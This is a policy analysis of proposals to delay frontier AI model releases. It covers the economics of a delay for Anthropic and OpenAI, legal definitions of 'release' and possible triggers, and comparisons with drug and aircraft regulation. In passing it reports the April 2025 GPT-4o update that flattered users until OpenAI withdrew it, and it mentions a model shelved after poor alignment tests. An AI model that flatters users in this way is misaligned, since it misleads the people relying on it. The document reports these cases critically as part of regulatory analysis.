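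Researchers could answer this question sooner with records of individual tests, since each model goes through dozens of them. They could look at whether companies drop the slow tests first after a rival launches, and whether the dropped tests would have caught the flaws that customers later report. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposed law could collect these records during testing, instead of relying on what employees remember months later.

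## Whether slower sales would slow research

The three camps disagree about what happens to a company's research while a finished model earns nothing. The first assumes that research continues as before. The second expects it to slow down, because sales pay for chips. The third has reason to fear that it would speed up, because serving fewer customers would free chips for research. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the financial figures it had to publish allow a rough check of these expectations.

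### How sales support research

The most obvious link between sales and research is money. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You).

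Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

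Only part of the revenue from each sale is left over for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship model, and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to serve customers.

Investors supply much of the rest. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. OpenAI relies more heavily on investors. Sacra's figures show that it took in $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while Epoch AI reports that it committed about $50 billion to computing for the year. A delay could therefore hurt OpenAI's research more by discouraging investors than by reducing sales.

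A somewhat lower valuation wouldn't stop a company from raising money. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion by selling about 6.7 per cent of the company. At a valuation 10 per cent lower, it would have had to sell about 7.5 per cent to raise the same amount. When the US government held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026, neither company had a listed share price that would have shown how investors reacted. Shareholders who want faster launches can sell their shares, but they can't easily vote for a change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

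Google's and Meta's AI labs get computing power from parent companies that earn their money from other businesses, so a release delay would constrain their research less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Users also help research by finding faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that they complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. Delaying a release postpones such discoveries about the newest model, though developers still get data from older ones. Giving a few hundred organisations early access can reveal some faults, but they won't use the model in all the ways that millions of people do.

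The evidence that launches attract staff is weaker. Researchers may well want to see people use their work, and a successful product raises the value of the shares they hold. But if every company has to wait a few weeks, researchers have little reason to change jobs.

### How companies divide their chips

Serving customers takes computing power that researchers could use. Companies rarely publish how much, but there are some estimates:

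| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60 per cent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.9–10.6 billion | $7.5–8.4 billion | 48–59 per cent |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79 per cent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95 per cent |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before listing their shares. Epoch AI compiled the Anthropic figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative.

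The OpenAI range combines two rough methods. The low end, $7.9 billion, is the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), minus Sacra's figure of $8.4 billion for the cost of serving customers. For the high end, TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft, while the direct cost of its revenue was $7.5 billion. The high estimate assumes all the money paid to Microsoft bought computing power.

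Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it divided its chips between customers and research in the third quarter of 2026. Customers probably took a larger share than in 2025, because revenue per dollar of computing rose from about 66 cents that year to $1.72 in the quarter. An even split seems a reasonable guess.

A company's researchers can also easily use chips that come free for a few weeks, because most of their computing goes on work other than one enormous training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12 per cent of Z.ai's and 23 per cent of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

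### Thirty days without a new model

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came to $16.96 billion over 92 days, so 30 days of sales were worth about $5.5 billion, nearly a third of the total. A delay to one new model puts only a fraction of this at risk, because customers can still buy the older ones. The fraction depends on the share of sales the new model would have won, *m*, and on the share of those sales, *l*, that Anthropic would lose completely instead of making with an older model. The share of quarterly revenue at risk is then

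(30/92) × *m* × *l*

| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales the new model would win (*m*) | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Share of those sales lost completely (*l*) | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Share of quarterly revenue at risk | 0.7 per cent | 9.8 per cent |
| Revenue at risk | $0.11 billion | $1.66 billion |
| Compared with the $69.8 billion due within a year | 0.2 per cent | 2.4 per cent |

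The values of *m* and *l* are assumptions, and some evidence supports each end of the range. According to You and Bye, revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because so many people have yet to adopt them, which supports the low end. A new model can also reduce revenue when it comes with a lower price. Nolan reported that Anthropic lost about $600 million between the second and third quarters to discounts and to price cuts on new versions. Delaying such cuts for 30 days might save more than the $110 million in the low case.

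But customers can quickly move work to a rival's newer model. Usage charges made up 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Contracts guaranteed only another $13.8 billion, less than one quarter's sales.

Third-quarter revenue may show what such moves cost. *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely grew from July to September. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because OpenAI's Astra was impressive and customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, though others attribute it to the season.

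Anthropic's later revenue gives a rough check on the example. The company released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in late September. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, up from an average of about $68 billion in the third quarter. The difference is about $1 billion a month. Even if the two models caused the whole increase, holding both back for 30 days would have cost Anthropic about 6 per cent of a quarter's revenue, plus whatever it lost from customers who left rather than wait.

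In the high case, Anthropic's operating loss would grow from $567 million to about $2.2 billion if costs stayed the same, which would be unwelcome shortly before it sells shares. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It also spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts in the quarter, three times the revenue it would lose in the high case, and could presumably sign fewer of them if it had fewer customers.

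### When a delay speeds research up

Companies order computing power long before they need it. OpenAI says that these commitments are made years in advance, and that capacity sometimes exceeds what customers use and sometimes falls short. A short delay in releasing products would therefore leave a company with the same number of chips but less work for them.

Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing is about $3.2 billion per 30 days. If that were split evenly, serving customers and research would each get $1.6 billion. Under the high assumptions, Anthropic loses 30 per cent of its sales during the delay, which frees 30 per cent of the chips that serve customers. If all the freed chips go to research, research gets 30 per cent more computing power for a month, equal to nine extra days. Under the low assumptions, it gains only about 14 hours.

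Research may lose some of this later, when lower revenue buys fewer chips. If *L* is the share of sales lost during the delay, *C* is spending on computing over the same period and *s* is the share of computing that serves customers, research gains

*L* × *C* × *s*

at first. If the company later cuts its computing budget in proportion to the lost revenue, research loses

*L* × *C* × (1 − *s*)

With an even split between customers and research, research eventually loses as much as it gained, so the delay only makes the research happen earlier. If customers take 40 per cent, research eventually loses one and a half times what it gained. But a company with large reserves might not cut its computing budget at all. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it believes it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If that is right, research would probably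 be one of the last things it cut.

A delay of this length would hardly slow research, which is mostly good news for the first camp. It would also give the company more computing power for building the next model while the public was getting no new ones, which supports the third camp's warning. Only a separate limit on research computing would prevent that increase.

Developers cannot move every chip from serving customers to research. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell through other companies' clouds, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may not be able to reassign the chips there. Those chips made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic has spent years building to assign work to different kinds of chips at different suppliers. The software is meant to keep costs down, but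 it should also make the rest of Anthropic's chips easier to reassign.

More importantly, the chips may not stay free. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, and in June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found demand growing much faster than supply. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that when Anthropic runs short, it has to limit usage, turn new customers away for a time or pay more for extra capacity. In such a shortage, other customers would quickly use the spare chips to run older models. Research would gain little, but Anthropic would also lose little revenue, because it would be selling everything its chips could produce.

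### Companies that do research without products

DeepMind did research for years with almost nothing to sell to the public. Google bought it in 2014 and paid for its losses, which reached about £477 million in 2019. That year Google's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. During those years DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. But in 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT launched, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put the combined group to work on Gemini, a commercial model.

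Safe Superintelligence is a more recent case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. In an interview that November, Sutskever argued that large rivals spend so much on serving customers that their advantage in research is smaller than it looks. The way companies divide their chips suggests he has a point, but the largest rivals still spend far more on research. Three billion dollars would have paid for about four weeks of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about eight weeks of its research computing if half its computing went to research.

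Z.ai sold products but earned very little from them. In the first half of 2025 it spent nearly seven times its revenue on computing for research, and a little over a year later it had the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills.

Research doesn't need product revenue as long as somebody else is willing to pay for it. DeepMind's owner and Z.ai's investors both had reason to expect products eventually. Funders could still expect products after a fixed delay, but they might not be able to under a ban with no end date. DeepMind and Z.ai also spent far less than a frontier developer does now, so their funding isn't evidence that investors would pay $10 billion a quarter for research with no prospect of sales.

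### Could governments pay instead?

A government could make up for lost sales by paying for early access while the public waits. This would suit the first camp, since the state would get the newest capabilities. As CNAS suggests, governments could also use their position as customers to demand safer models.

The contracts so far are much too small to replace commercial revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it averaged at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, one year of the contract would nearly cover the low estimate for a 30-day delay to one model, but covering the high estimate would take more than 16 years.

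A government is also a risky customer to depend on. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on military use of the company's models. A company that relied on the government to pay for its research would find it harder to refuse the government's demands. Payments for early access could still help smaller developers, or cover specific costs such as secure computing for government testers.

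### How long is too long?

A permanent rule would cost more than one delayed launch. Suppose every new model comes out *d* days late and all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models. Its revenue then follows the same path as before, *d* days behind. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47 per cent, the share of revenue missing in any quarter is

1 − 1.47^(−*d*/92)

| Delay to every new model | Revenue lost | Loss in a quarter like the third of 2026 | Compared with average commitments due per quarter over the next year |
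|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6 per cent | $1.0 billion | 6 per cent |
| 30 days | 12 per cent | $2.0 billion | 11 per cent |
| 8 weeks | 21 per cent | $3.5 billion | 20 per cent |
| 6 months | 53 per cent | $9.0 billion | 52 per cent |

These estimates of lost sales are probably too high, since some growth comes from new customers for old models, and growth had already slowed from 144 per cent the quarter before. But they leave out losses from customers who switch permanently to a developer the rule doesn't cover.

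A delay of up to about a month would barely affect research at a company with Anthropic's finances, and might even speed it up for a while. With an eight-week delay, Anthropic would lose about $14 billion a year at its current size, roughly a tenth of its cash and available credit. Anthropic could still keep its research going, but a company with smaller reserves might have to cut back. OpenAI is more exposed because it already expects to spend far more than it earns. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI projects a total cash shortfall of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030.

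A six-month delay in releases would affect research as well as sales. Anthropic's commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $29 billion a quarter, well above its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs sales to keep growing or investors to keep lending. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue doesn't keep up. A delay with no fixed end could do similar damage sooner, because investors wouldn't know when the income would arrive.

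Companies could replace most of these assumptions with facts they already have. They know how much revenue each model brings in, how much of it comes from customers who used to pay for an older model, and which computing contracts they can reduce at short notice. They also know how many chips they use each day to serve customers and how many they use for research, so they could show how they reassign chips when a launch is delayed.

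Anthropic has especially useful records from June 2026, when the government made it suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. It could use its accounts to count how many Fable customers went back to Opus 4.8 and how many stopped paying, a direct measure of *l*. It could also check its computing logs to see whether researchers got the spare chips.

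## What counts as a release

A rule that delays new models has to define which models are new and what they must wait for. If delaying every new model by eight weeks would cost a company like Anthropic about $3.5 billion a quarter, its lawyers will have good reason to argue that its latest product is only an update to an old one.

A definition of "release" that is too narrow lets companies ship most of their progress as updates that never have to wait, while one that is too broad delays even repairs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o a few days after releasing it. The withdrawal was itself a change to the model customers were using, so a rule that delayed every change by eight weeks would have kept the flattering version in service until June, unless the rule made an exception for going back to an older version.

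### The words already in law

The EU, California and New York attach legal duties to a model's arrival on the market, so their laws have to define that moment. None of them requires a fixed wait before a launch. The EU's definitions are in Article 3 of its AI Act, and California's are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. An amendment to New York's RAISE Act, introduced in January 2026 as *An Act to amend the general business law*, uses nearly the same wording as California's.

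| Term | Law | Operative words | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | EU AI Act | "the first making available" in the EU | Covers AI models and the systems built on them. The supply must be commercial, but it can be free |
| Putting into service | EU AI Act | supply "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" | Covers AI systems, such as a chatbot, but not a model by itself |
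| Deploy | SB 53, RAISE Act | "make a frontier model available to a third party for use" | Leaves out access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model |
| Substantially modified | SB 53, RAISE Act | None | Large developers explain in their own published policies how they decide |

All of these terms can apply without a public release. A single outside customer is a third party, and supplying a model commercially to one company can place it on the EU market. "Putting into service" can even cover a developer's own use of a system. An older California law on training data comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "release", because it applies when a developer makes an AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians.

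A mistake about these terms has limited consequences today. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a developer that wrongly calls its model an update has only failed to publish a report. (New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.) If the law also required developers to wait before release, the same mistake would put a product on sale weeks too early.

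### When a changed model becomes a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official guidance on what counts as a release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and treats anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after launch, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

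The Commission applies a different test to a company that modifies somebody else's model. That company normally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then uses another 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to improve it. Under the guidelines, the developer still has the same model, but another company that made the same improvement would become the provider of a new one, because it would pass the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

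This suits the Commission's purpose. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and a broad definition of "model" stops them from escaping those duties by renaming a model. In a timing rule, the same definition would help developers avoid the rule, because the law would treat only the first sale as placing the model on the market, and every later improvement could go out at once. A developer could put a half-finished model on sale, wait out the delay, and then turn it into a frontier model through further training.

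The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025) that the Commission's position had already changed on several points between the draft and final versions.

California and New York leave the question to the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a company can then make small changes every day, judge each one too minor to report, and have a much more capable system after two months. The paper is mainly about systems that companies use internally, but its argument applies equally to models on sale. More than a year after SB 53 became law, California was still working out how detailed developers' policies should be and which companies the law should cover, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

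### Hard cases

The table shows how these laws would apply to seven awkward cases, assuming the model is large enough to be covered. Courts may read the laws differently.

| Case | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Same model, so no new placing on the market | Counts if the developer considers the change substantial |
| Rollout to a few users | The first commercial supply of a new model counts | Counts from the first outside user, unless the main purpose is evaluation |
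| "Preview" label | The label makes no difference | The label makes no difference |
| New tool or longer running time | Same model, though the developer may have to update its risk report | Unclear, and the developer decides |
| Cheaper version | New if it has its own large pretraining run, probably not if the developer derived it from an existing model | Counts as a new model only if it is above the computing threshold |
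| Limited access | Counts if the supply is commercial, even if it is free | Counts unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| Downloadable weights | The first upload to a public site counts | Counts |

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have passed through both columns without a wait. OpenAI kept the model's name and changed its manner much more than its abilities. In the EU it would have been the same model. In California, OpenAI would have decided for itself whether flattery was a substantial modification, and since its own tests had missed the problem, it would have had little reason to think so. (GPT-4o came out before SB 53, which might not have covered a model of its size anyway.)

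OpenAI may have quietly rolled out a model in autumn 2026. On 2 November, 新智元's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra in its coding product, Codex, before announcing it. The evidence was a billing breakdown, posted by a user called Token Gremlin, that attributed 80 per cent of the account's calls to GPT-6 Astra and 19.8 per cent to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux joined the discussion with a remark about resetting a countdown, which doesn't confirm anything. OpenAI later released a model with that name, so the story is plausible, but a single screenshot is weak evidence and can't show how many customers were using the model.

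If the story is true, it shows how much depends on facts that outsiders don't have. Under the EU guidelines, GPT-6.2 Astra would be a new model only if it had its own pretraining run. Under California law, the user was a third party, so OpenAI would have needed to publish its safety report by then, unless the use was mainly for evaluation. A customer's ordinary, billed work would be hard to describe as evaluation, but a company could argue that it was comparing two versions. Only five weeks earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in alignment tests, so customers might well have wanted to see its successor's results before using it.

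A timing rule that counted a product as released once it had its first outside user would stop these trials during the wait. It would also stop the kind of staged release that Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports.

A model's label doesn't reliably show who can use it. A rule that exempted previews would have treated Claude Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale, the same as the "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google launched in March 2025. Developers would soon have started calling everything a preview. The AI Act does exempt some temporary testing of AI systems in real-world conditions, but the developer has to meet a set of legal requirements rather than just label the system a preview.

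Limited access creates a bigger problem for people who want to slow public releases while letting governments and security teams use new models. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview mainly to find flaws in their own software, not to evaluate the model, so the programme would probably count as deployment under California's definition. A government laboratory that tests a model would fit the exception, but an intelligence agency that uses it for daily work would not. If lawmakers copied either state's definition into a timing rule, they would block much of the access this group wants to keep. To avoid that, they would have to exempt approved organisations or purposes and decide how large an exempt programme could grow before it counted as a public release.

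Developers can also make an old model do more without changing its weights. Many recent models perform better when given more time, and a model with access to a web browser or a company's computers can do things that it can't do in a chat window. OpenAI's always-on agent, Dots, is an example of how much a product can change what customers get from a model. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists new tools and more running time as possible reasons to update a risk report. But the developer judges whether the change is material, and it still counts as the same model under the guidelines.

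Cheaper versions also cause trouble because people can run more of them. GPT-6.1 Sol may not have been able to do anything that GPT-6 Astra couldn't, but it reportedly cost a fifth as much, so customers, including criminals, could run about five times as much of it for the same money. For some dangers, such as automated hacking, that could matter as much as a modest gain in ability.

Downloadable weights are the simplest case at first, because the upload is the release. But other people can then improve the model and post their own versions. The Commission accepts that few such modifications currently pass its one-third threshold, so a timing rule that used the same test would allow nearly all of them to be released immediately.

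### Choosing a trigger

A law could start the wait when a developer gives a model a new name. Anyone could check this, but a developer could avoid the wait by keeping the old name. The company would then lose some attention, since "GPT-7" makes a better headline than "an improved GPT-6", so the rule might slightly ease competition over launch dates. It would do less to slow the improvements themselves. It could also apply to models that aren't really new. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names and safeguards but the same weights.

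**Training compute**, the amount of computing power used to train a model, is harder to disguise with a label, but it is also hard to measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, shows why. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated part counts. It is also unclear whether to count the computing power that an older model used to write the new model's training data. Companies would choose the counting methods that kept them just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit their training to detect this.

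The EU's one-third test has another loophole if a law applies it to a developer's own updates. A developer could make three updates, each using 30 per cent of the original computing power, without triggering a wait, even though together they would use 90 per cent. Adding up the updates since the last review would close that loophole, but the test would still miss improvements that need little training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is OpenAI's small o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Training o3-mini probably took well under the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which SB 53 begins to apply.

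**A measured gain in ability** is closer to what regulators care about. Suppose a new version has to wait if it scores at least five points higher on an agreed test than the version before it. A developer that improves its model by two points at a time could make ten updates and gain 20 points without waiting. If the law instead compares each version with the last one that went through the wait, the third update is six points higher and has to wait. This fix is easy, and any rule on gradual updates would need something like it.

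The choice of test is more difficult. Small differences in scores, such as the one between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, can fall within the margin of error, so a very low threshold would delay some models by chance. A general index can also hide a large jump in one dangerous skill. And a developer could switch off some of a model's abilities for the test and restore them later. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more basic objection that triggers based on dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

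**The number of users** is a natural measure of how far a mistake can spread. A release to a small share of users can still be very large, since one per cent of a service with 500 million users is five million people. Counting customers can understate a release, because a single business customer may build the model into an app that millions of people use, and a developer could sell through a few such customers to keep its own count low. For some dangers the count hardly matters, because one skilled attacker with access to a strong hacking model could do a great deal of harm.

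**A change in behaviour** is the only one of these triggers with a good chance of catching the GPT-4o update. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues studied how to measure such changes for the Commission in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025). They suggest comparing what two versions can do, or their answers to individual questions. A method that takes less effort is to estimate the change from how the developer altered the model, for instance from the amount of extra training and data.

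Comparing individual answers can reveal differences that an overall score hides. Suppose two versions each get 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82 per cent of the questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they really agree on 91 per cent, a simple score that corrects for chance is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

where 1 would mean that they always give the same answer and 0 that they agree no more than chance would predict. The two versions are equally accurate, but they are only halfway between unrelated and identical.

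A developer could train the new version to repeat the old answers to any questions it expected, so the regulator would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The measure also treats good and bad changes alike. An update that makes a model refuse requests to write computer viruses changes its behaviour a lot, but it shouldn't be delayed. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

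A regulator could use several triggers and make a model wait if it meets any of them. This would be harder to evade, but it would also delay more harmless updates.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to deal with medical software that keeps changing. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the agency can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might create. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying to the FDA each time.

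For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of test scans. If the manufacturer later wanted the program to look for tumours as well, that change would be outside the plan, and the manufacturer would have to apply again.

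The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn in use. A change is not a "substantial modification" if the developer planned it and the original assessment covered it. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether the same idea could work for general-purpose models. A developer would have to show in advance how much a given amount of extra training could change a model's behaviour. They knew of no technique for this and doubted that one would appear soon.

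A plan doesn't have to predict the result, though, if it requires the developer to check the result before customers get it. For a frontier model, a regulator might approve in advance speed improvements, repairs, stronger safeguards and a return to any earlier approved version. The developer could ship these immediately if the model's scores on hacking and biology tests stayed within agreed limits, and would have to record every change. New tools, longer running times and larger gains would go through the full wait. This would keep repairs from being delayed and let the regulator see silent updates.

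The main difficulty is choosing the tests. A stroke detector has one intended use, and doctors can check its answers, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A plan approved in early 2025 would have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o only if somebody had thought to include a good test for flattery. Developers would also ask for approval of categories as broad as "better reasoning", which could include nearly everything they do.

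### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies rather than models. In their example, the law would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Ball later advised the White House on AI and now works at OpenAI.

Such a company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and on how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or add substantially to the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. Banks and insurers already work under similar rules, because their products change quickly and depend on how well the whole company manages risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast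 these products with medicines, which change slowly and don't suddenly become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, because courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

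They give more weight to the objection that the rule would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Z.ai may be an example. Judging by what it spent on computing in the first half of 2025, its research budget may have been well below $1 billion that year, yet its GLM-5.3 later led the open-weight models in cyber skills. A lower threshold would cover more such companies, but also some that are far from the frontier.

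Regulating the developer works better for disclosure than for timing. A company can report every three months without anyone deciding which of its models are new, but a waiting period has to start and end with particular events. If the law requires a waiting period for every "large gain in ability", the regulator still needs a test, a threshold and a version to compare with. Regulating the developer does give the company a reason to record all its changes, including the small ones, so that a regulator can see when they add up to a new model.

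## Laws that gate the market and let research continue

Companies can study new drugs, aircraft and chemicals for years before they may sell them. Supporters of slower AI releases can rightly cite the laws in these industries as proof that a law can hold back sales while research continues. But these laws also restrict research, because each lets a company use an unapproved product only for certain purposes, and usually on a small scale.

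### New drugs

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. To run a trial, a company has to ship the drug to doctors, so it needs an exemption. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets the terms of that exemption.

A drug meant only for test tubes or laboratory animals needs no application, as long as the company follows the shipping rules. Before giving the drug to people, the company must file its research plan and safety data with the FDA. The trial can start 30 days later unless the agency objects. An ethics board also reviews the trial, and participants normally have to give informed consent.

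Trials then grow in three phases. The last column of this table shows the chance that at least one of *n* participants has a side effect that occurs in one person in 1,000, which is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main purpose | Chance of seeing the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Learn how the body handles the drug at rising doses | 2 to 8 per cent |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether it works and find common side effects | 26 per cent with 300 people |
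| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh its benefits against its risks | 95 per cent with 3,000 people |

Small early trials limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, but they show little about rare harms. Watching the same 80 people for another eight weeks would do little to reveal a reaction that none of them is prone to.

The company also can't use the trial to start selling the drug. It may not promote the drug as safe or effective, and it may not test market it. It needs the FDA's written permission to charge participants, and can then recover only the direct cost of supplying the drug. Once it has enough data to apply for approval, it may not drag the trial out. It has to report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can suspend the trial at any time.

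"Expanded access" lets some patients get an unapproved drug for treatment outside an ordinary trial. It is the nearest thing in drug law to a programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A company that charges for expanded access has to assure the FDA that charging won't interfere with getting the drug approved. Without a similar condition in an AI law, a developer could keep enlarging its limited-access programme and never go through the public-release process.

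Drug approval takes far longer than anything people have proposed for AI. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time from trial application to approval was 8.3 years, or 7.0 years for drugs in an expedited programme. If the lead on Epoch AI's index kept changing every seven weeks, it would change about 60 times in 8.3 years.

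Companies spend most of that time gathering evidence. The median company spent 7.2 years on development, or 6.0 with a faster programme, before it applied for approval. The FDA aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of the filing date, which falls 60 days after submission. An eight-week pause before an AI launch would delay the product but would not necessarily produce any such evidence.

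### When research moves abroad

Getting permission for a trial can also take much longer than 30 days. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for an early meeting with the FDA and its trial application. Ethics approval and contracts can add up to 13 months after that. With the official 30-day review, the total can exceed two years, of which the review is less than 4 per cent.

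HHS says that early trials are moving to countries where companies can start sooner, and that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials overtook America's in 2021. Delays in America probably don't fully explain the shift, since China was also investing heavily in biotechnology. Companies also lose some time by running studies that the FDA doesn't require. The FDA is now testing a faster process for first trials in humans, and it says companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the necessary manufacturing data.

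This supports one part of the first camp's case. A drug company can escape American rules on research by moving that research to Shanghai, but it still needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug in Chicago. An American release rule that also covered foreign developers' sales in the United States would give developers no reason to move research abroad, though foreign developers could still win customers elsewhere.

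### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of an airliner, by issuing a type certificate, before airlines can fly passengers in it. But a manufacturer has to fly a design to show that it is safe, so the FAA also issues experimental certificates. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* lists their purposes, which include research, test flights for type certification, crew training, air racing and market surveys.

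An applicant for a research certificate must describe the experiment, estimate how many flights or hours it will need, and say where the flights will take place. The certificate lasts at most three years before it needs renewal.

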